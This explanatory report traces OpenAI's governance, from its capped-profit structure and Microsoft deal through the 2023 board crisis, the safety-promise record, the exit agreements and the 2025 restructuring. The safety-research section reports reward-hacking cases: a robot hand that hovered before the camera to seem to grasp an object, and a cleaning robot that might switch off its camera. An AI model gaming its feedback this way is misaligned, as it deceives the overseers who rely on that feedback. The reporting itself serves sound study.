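The reported 2023 definition was a big concession. It changed the directors' task from judging what a machine could do, as in 2019, to judging whether it could make enough money to pay the early investors in full. An AI that could outperform people at most jobs would not have counted as AGI until it could also earn about $100 billion. OpenAI still told its investors that the mission came before their profits, but the nonprofit could withhold AGI from Microsoft only once the technology could earn those investors their full returns.

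Accounts of the 2023 agreement differ. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said at the trial that it extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* and GeekWire both reported that, under the terms in force until October 2025, a declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's access. Both accounts could be partly right if Microsoft gained rights to some AGI technology but not to later models, but this is speculation.

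Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether the company had achieved AGI; a panel would have to confirm it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's broader rights to the technology would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Transformer noted that it wasn't clear what definition of AGI the panel would use. In February 2026, the companies said the definition in their contract had not changed, but they didn't say what it was.

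Six months after the panel's creation, the companies removed the clause altogether. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, which The Information put at $38 billion. In return, OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company and license its technology to Microsoft's competitors. The changes reduced Microsoft's power over OpenAI's business, but the nonprofit lost its contractual right to keep AGI from Microsoft.

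### Reactions and later scholarship

Many of the first reactions were sceptical. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) wrote that OpenAI would stop being a nonprofit and become a "chimerical entity". That was legally inaccurate, since the charity still existed and was in charge, but most of its work had moved into the partnership. TechCrunch reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2020) compared a 100-fold return to the return on an early investment in an extremely successful company. Few investors do that well, so the cap would have made little difference to most of them.

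Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz later traced how the nonprofit controlled each company beneath it. They took the legal structure seriously and criticized people who treated OpenAI as an ordinary technology company with an odd board. They argued that the charity's purpose was supposed to guide the entire business, and that directors who worried they could no longer supervise the chief executive were right to act. But they thought protecting that purpose would be "a heroic task" when investors and employees could make so much money, especially since regulators' budgets were shrinking.

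Most of the other legal scholars Fried and Reiter survey expected boards like OpenAI's to do too little. Roberto Tallarita argued that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive at a company that needed so much cash. A note in the *Harvard Law Review* described employees with equity as "superstakeholders", who would care more about profit than the mission. Gad Weiss pointed out that venture capitalists provide money in stages, so they can put pressure on a startup before each payment.

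Fried and Reiter worry more that such a board will do too much. They call its members "agents without principals", because investors can't replace them and nobody can give them a good financial incentive to pursue something as vague as humanity's benefit. The directors could therefore ruin the investors and also set back their own mission. The paper has only two examples of boards with this much freedom, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers. The description is also an imperfect fit for OpenAI, because a charity's directors answer to the attorneys general, at least in theory. But Fried and Reiter identify a real gap, which is that OpenAI carefully limited directors' financial conflicts and had no comparable way of checking whether they were good at the job.

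In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. Such a committee might help directors get the information they lack, but it would still depend on the same investors for money.

### Did the structure protect the mission?

The best argument for the 2019 design is that it brought in money donors were not going to provide while keeping legal control with the charity. Investors had no legal right to demand profits or choose the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft alone committed $13 billion, about 100 times what donors had given from 2016 to 2019. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken the risk when nobody else would. Without outside investors, OpenAI might have kept its independence but had little effect on how anyone built AGI.

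The case against it is that OpenAI soon needed more money, which investors could refuse to provide. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The next month, the companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion, which they didn't disclose for nearly two years. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that much revenue before making its next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team.

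Altman may have been flattering an investor in 2021, and a revenue target doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected safety. Still, this is hard to reconcile with asking people to think of their investment as a donation. That warning protected OpenAI from complaints about money it had already received, but the company planned to spend billions on computers and would keep needing more money from investors who could refuse.

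The evidence from 2021 and 2022 supports the critics' account of how the structure worked from day to day. Microsoft could influence OpenAI's priorities without a board seat. But the directors could still legally dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, as they did in November 2023.

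## The 2023 board crisis and the record on safety promises

OpenAI's certificate and bylaws did not require any safety research, but its staff began some within six months of the launch. In June 2016 John Schulman, one of the founding researchers, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and two others. Most of them worked at Google or a university at the time, so OpenAI deserves only part of the credit. Amodei joined OpenAI soon afterwards, and Christiano and Olah followed.

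The paper turned vague worries into engineering problems, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its camera because its makers reward it for seeing no mess. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket to find out what happens, or apply habits it learned in an office to a factory floor. Nobody can watch it all day, so it has to learn good behaviour from little feedback.

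In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for the feedback problem:

1. A program tries out various actions. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that agrees with the person's choices. If it gives two clips scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance.
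3. The first program practises to get higher scores, and the person then judges clips of its new behaviour.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. But with the same method, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

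OpenAI later used this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. Its best-known early safety research therefore made its products much easier to sell. The research was widely useful, but its commercial value makes OpenAI's spending on "safety" a poor measure of how much profit it was willing to give up.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced the departure of Amodei, its vice-president of research. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported them. The group, which included his sister Daniela and Jack Clark, announced Anthropic in May 2021.

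Amodei has put more emphasis on safety. He told Fortune in 2023 that his group had believed strongly that AI models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger wasn't enough without work on safety. In a 2024 podcast he denied that the group had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal, and said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision.

There was also a fight over who would run OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains part of the deposition Sutskever gave in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. In it, OpenAI's lawyer read from a memo in which Sutskever had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. He admitted that he didn't know the terms precisely, but he thought they were unfair.

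These accounts are compatible. A researcher would have had good reason to want to run OpenAI's research whether they thought the company was careless about safety or were simply ambitious.

OpenAI lost many of its most experienced safety researchers, including Christiano, who left separately in early 2021. It hired Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, from DeepMind to lead its alignment work. Karnofsky left the board that year because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded a competitor. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board.

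### The board in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors at the start of 2023. Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left by the summer, and the board did not replace them. That left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Under the bylaws, four of the six could remove the other two without warning or a stated reason. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, they could also dismiss its chief executive.

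Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, and one or all of them asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also sent them a memo criticizing Brockman.

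Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". As a result, Altman never got the chance to correct any mistakes in it.

The memo was quite likely to contain mistakes, since most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating what another executive had told her, and he never asked that executive. He also repeated a claim that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from an earlier job, without checking with Brockman. The memo named several people the board might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not know of anyone following this up, and he said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to some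 of them himself.

He had not always sided with Toner either. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he told Altman he would support removing her. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out over the article.

### Was Altman candid with the board?

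On 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", as Fortune (2023) reported. The board gave no examples, and the directors offered almost none until 2024. Much of the evidence comes from testimony at the 2026 trial.

Toner testified that there was "no single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not knowing much. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about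 hearing nothing before the release, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

OpenAI failed to inform the board about ChatGPT's launch, but that isn't proof of dishonesty. The company released it as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Toner's more serious accusations, made on a podcast, were that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI said that Altman had held the fund as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it. That answers a charge of profiteering, but the directors still needed to know about his ownership, because OpenAI had promised investors and the public that it would manage its directors' conflicts of interest.

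Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Altman had told Murati the legal department had cleared a model to skip this review. When asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no".

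Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. But he had never asked the lawyer, Jason Kwon, about it, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. So the accusation depends mainly on Murati's account. There may have been other lapses. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article that says the board had already discovered a breach of the safety board's procedures.

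Musk's lawyer also confronted Altman with a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", DW reported. Altman answered such accusations at the trial by saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Two of the directors who succeeded Toner and McCauley, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had defended him in The Economist in May 2024, writing that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him forthcoming on all relevant issues. Those six months came after the board had fired him for not being forthcoming, so they are little evidence of how he behaved before.

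Several senior people independently said that Altman told different people different things, so it is hard to dismiss the board's complaint as a misunderstanding. However, some of them are now his competitors. Murati's view was also more complicated than the memo suggests. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to stay.

### Five days in November

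| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 November | They tell Altman minutes before the announcement, and Microsoft about one minute before. They also remove Brockman from the board, and he resigns from the company |
| Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November | The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic's leaders |
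| Sunday 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's office, but the board appoints Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. About 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to join them, including Sutskever |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman and hand over to new directors |

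Murati's position was very important because employees would have found the decision easier to accept if their new boss had defended it. She did not defend it, and her name was first on the staff letter. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday evening. When Altman asked whether things looked good or bad, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

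In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said Murati wanted to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind". But Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that they had not followed a process anyone could trust. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

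The directors could have cited her complaints to justify their decision, but this would have exposed her as a source. They seem to have made the basic mistake of not agreeing with her beforehand on what she would say in public.

The talks with Anthropic probably made things worse. Sutskever testified that he didn't know who made the first approach. The proposal was to merge the two companies and have Anthropic take over the leadership. He was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. A merger might have been good for safety, but employees angry about losing their chief executive were unlikely to welcome one from a rival company.

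Executives warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever recalled her putting it more directly. She was right about the law, because the directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose and not to the company's survival. But it was a terrible way to persuade people whose work and savings were in the company. Sutskever thought she might be right in some extreme case, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

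Sutskever signed the staff letter and later said he did so to try to save the company. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign" because Sutskever had signed.

Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to choose the chief executive. But Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so a new group there could have continued much of the same work. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She had supported the partnership but found this terrifying.

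Altman did not get everything he wanted. He and Brockman returned to the company but not immediately to the board, and he agreed to an outside investigation. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Taylor and Summers joined him, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the investigation, and chose two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to run it, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

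- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to his removal, and the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors and customers.
- The board acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
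- It had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also added three directors, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

The review's summary does not clear Altman, although people sometimes treat the review as having done so. Conduct can justify removal without requiring it, and the summary doesn't state whether Altman had been candid. It confirms that the directors described their reasons honestly, but doesn't state whether those reasons were correct. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters the directors had acted in good faith.

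The finding about safety is harder to assess. Fan and Nguyen note that concerns about AI safety were given as the reason for the dismissal, and the review contradicts this. But the directors also complained about what Altman had told people about safety procedures. They could have lost trust in him over that without believing any particular product was dangerous. A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem, even if WilmerHale was right about the immediate cause.

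OpenAI did not publish a full report, so nobody outside can check how the lawyers weighed Murati's or Sutskever's evidence. The committee that hired the lawyers consisted of two directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation. Zilis testified that her main concern about the affair was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

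### Did nonprofit control fail, or did this board use it badly?

Altman has argued that the board's control failed. He said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him, but that in practice it "didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider reported that OpenAI's lawyer had him clarify at the trial that the old board technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. That clarification is correct, since nobody overruled the directors. They gave in because they thought the alternative was losing the company.

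*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, has the most detailed theory of why they had to. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for what happens to public companies that try to do good at the expense of profit. A buyer who would abandon the good works can offer shareholders a higher price. Each small shareholder knows that one vote hardly matters, so even those who care about the mission sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore abandon the good works themselves.

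OpenAI had no such shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that it had created a more powerful group by giving employees and Microsoft a share of future profits. Ordinary investors can only sell their shares or sue, but these "superstakeholders" can shut the company down, because researchers can leave and Microsoft can withdraw its computing power.

The money involved was certainly large. Employees were waiting to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, and some investors were considering valuing their stakes at zero. When the sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.)

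Still, the chapter describes its own account of the crisis as speculation. Almost everyone signed the letter, including safety staff, and the signers complained about the process and the harm to the mission. Some probably wanted to protect their shares. Others liked Altman, followed their colleagues, or were annoyed that nobody would tell them why he had gone. Staff with ordinary salaries might have revolted too. We can't tell from the letter which motive mattered most.

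The chapter's remedies are also uncertain. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety targets, but somebody has to set the targets and judge whether they are met, and a danger may appear years after employees own the shares. According to the chapter, becoming a public benefit corporation probably would not have prevented what happened.

There is at least as much evidence that the directors used their power badly. WilmerHale found that they had not conducted a full inquiry. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, a surprising misjudgment after eight years of working with them. The directors relied heavily on Murati without securing her public support. Most importantly, they never gave the staff a convincing example of what Altman had done.

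In the directors' defence, an open inquiry would have given Altman time to organize against them, which Sutskever thought he would do. But they could have investigated quietly through a law firm, or prepared a detailed statement to publish when they fired him. Filling the empty board seats earlier would also have helped, since a larger, more experienced board would have been harder to dismiss as amateurs.

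The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost so quickly, but not why a charity's directors needed the consent of employees with shares and of a major supplier to replace a chief executive. OpenAI created that dependence by raising money and paying staff through the capped-profit company. A better board might have won in 2023, but it would have faced the same pressure the next time it wanted to do something costly.

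Fried and Reiter worry more about boards that do too much, and they cite that risk to explain why Anthropic has a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the people who guard its mission. OpenAI's investors had no kill switch, but most of the directors who dismissed Altman were gone within a week.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this effort.

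The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. Spread evenly over four years, this comes to 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, the team's share in the fourth year would have been about 0.6% of the total.

The team did produce research, including a December 2023 test of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. After this training, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

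Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, less than a year into its four-year programme. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had explained whether the 20% would come in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end.

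OpenAI's main reply came that August, after US senators asked whether it would keep the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This has some support in the 2023 announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power specifically for controlling superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is broad enough to include work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving offensive answers. Altman did not say how much OpenAI had allocated.

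The four years don't end until July 2027, but the team that was supposed to use the computers no longer exists, so it would be a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that it hasn't missed the deadline.

On 17 May 2024, Leike explained his resignation, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He soon joined Anthropic. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing so. In a longer post, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had helped make the world aware of AGI's risks and would delay releases if it needed to. They did not answer the complaint about computing power.

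OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that safety would be part of everyone's work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this. A separate safety team is easy for the rest of a company to ignore, and people who work alongside the developers may notice problems sooner. But a separate team also has a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader who can resign in protest.

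### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

On the same day that Leike criticized OpenAI, the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize it and to keep the agreement secret, which explained why so few former employees had spoken out. Staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and said the shares he expected to give up were about 85% of his family's wealth.

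Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He wrote that he hadn't known about the clause, should have known, and was embarrassed. Vox then published documents that made it hard to believe he hadn't known. The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, the holding company for employees' stakes, gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling, and Altman had signed it. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives do sign long documents without reading every page. But other senior managers had signed exit papers containing the threat, and OpenAI had used it to pressure people who hesitated.

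OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. This was a proper and quick remedy, but it came only after the press had found out about the terms.

These agreements weakened nearly every other safety promise, because OpenAI's voluntary commitments were hard to check from outside and the public depended on insiders to report when it broke them. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had a hotline. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI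 said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

### The 2024 resignations and the new safety committee

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI responded by defending its record and its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Drawing on extracts from a book about OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported that many who left with Sutskever thought the company no longer cared enough about aligning AI with humanity's interests.

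Not everyone who left agreed with Kokotajlo. Schulman moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, but he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. Sutskever, whose departure seemed the most obvious protest, testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. When he testified, he still owned a valuable stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Murati left in September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October to work more independently. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

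The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into about a week and sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, including Altman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety procedures and make recommendations to the full board, on which he also sat. This did little to reassure people who thought the problem was that nobody could overrule him.

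OpenAI strengthened the committee in September. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Nearly nine years earlier, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to dangerous releases. The changed committee was the closest OpenAI had come to that, but its members were all OpenAI directors, and the board could revoke the power it had given them. In 2025, California and Delaware required OpenAI to keep the committee's powers as one condition of accepting its restructuring.

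## The 2025 restructuring and the conditions two states set

By late 2024, OpenAI's investors wanted it to abandon its capped-profit structure. They had just invested $6.6 billion that would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, later made $22.5 billion in funding conditional on the same change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

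On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a plan that went well beyond removing the cap. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would exchange its claim on the company's profits for some of the shares. It would then hire its own staff and pay for projects in health care, education and science. The plan gave the charity no say over how the company built AGI.

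### Why OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control

OpenAI's main argument for restructuring was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had thought building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California, states that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion.

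OpenAI also argued that the charity would be better off. Donors had given it $137 million in cash, and the new shares would make it one of the richest nonprofits in history. Finally, OpenAI complained that the old structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

The first argument explains why OpenAI needed ordinary shares but not why the charity had to lose control, because a company can sell shares to investors while one shareholder keeps the right to choose the board. OpenAI adopted that arrangement ten months later and kept its investors.

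The complaint about the board is even weaker. The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the directors could already consider investors' interests whenever this served the mission, but couldn't favour investors at the mission's expense.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that having a well-funded charity alongside the company would leave the company too free to become a "normal company".

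### Control as the charity's main asset

The open letter went to both attorneys general on 17 April 2025. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, along with several law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that it was not enough for the charity to get a fair price.

Control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's charitable purpose directly, while money helps only if the charity can use it to get similar influence, which the signatories thought was no longer possible in practice. They imagined a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

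They also pointed out that OpenAI had not offered to pay the charity for control. The charity's new shares would only replace its existing claim on the profits.

This is a strong argument against the December plan, mainly because OpenAI wanted the charity to spend its money on things only loosely connected to how AGI turns out. The claim that no price could ever be enough is less convincing. The charity's directors used their control to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023 but backed down within a week. A charity with $100 billion for independent safety research might achieve more than a board that can't enforce its decisions. The signatories partly recognized this problem, since they also asked for the board to have its own staff, budget and information.

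They listed 13 questions for the states to put to OpenAI. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told Congress that OpenAI's structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and September 2024.

The civic leaders who had petitioned California eight days earlier wanted to move the charity's assets to independent organizations. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those assets were mainly its stake in the company, and that nobody had diverted them. They added that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also runs a company under a nonprofit. Mozilla isn't a close match because its foundation owns the whole company and has no outside shareholders to satisfy.

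### OpenAI keeps the charity in control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

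OpenAI may also have wanted protection from a takeover. In February Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the charity, a bid OpenAI called a sham. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly to fend off such bids. These rights would protect OpenAI's managers from its large investors as well as from Musk, as long as the charity's directors sided with the managers.

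The restructuring still removed the cap on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. He had a point, since competition makes enormous profits less likely. But investors had little reason to mind a cap that would probably never take effect. Either they found it confusing, as OpenAI suggested, or they thought profits might be large enough to reach it.

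In a second letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why control of a PBC is weaker than the control the charity had held since 2019. A controlling shareholder can usually elect directors and vote on mergers, but it can't run the business directly, as the charity could.

Those directors must also balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whoever elected them. If the charity dismissed a director for choosing profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. According to the letter, no shareholder had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit in any reported case in over a decade. The letter therefore asked for a certificate that put the mission first in every decision, as the old operating agreement had, but the states got this only for some decisions.

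In June two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a website that collected material about the restructuring, Altman's integrity, OpenAI's safety practices and its leaders' conflicts of interest. Most of it came from public documents and news reports, so the site was more useful as an index than as new evidence. The Tech Oversight Project had signed the April letter, so it was not neutral. The directors' outside businesses still matter to the restructuring, because the states later let the company's board decide which of its own members were independent.

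### What the charity gained and gave up

By September OpenAI was offering the charity at least $100 billion in equity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). The recapitalization closed on 28 October. The table compares OpenAI's figures for that date with a leaked, unofficial 2026 shareholder list reported by Particle News.

| Shareholder | At closing | Leaked 2026 list |
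|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion | 25.8% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 26.79% |
| SoftBank | Included in the row below | 11.66% |
| Other investors, current and former employees | 47% | About 36% |

The leaked figure for the Foundation's stake, 25.8%, is surprisingly high because OpenAI has sold new shares since the restructuring closed, which normally reduces existing shareholders' percentages. At the company's $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth about $220 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) puts it at close to $200 billion, or roughly 23%.

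The negotiations seem to have helped the charity. In January 2025 its planned stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) estimates was 9% to 19% of the company. The charity can also start spending sooner, because it no longer has to wait for profits above the cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) committed it to spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no timetable.

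The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to get more shares later. It pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares this could bring. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. That is possible, but the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, so the Foundation would also lose from a disaster before then.

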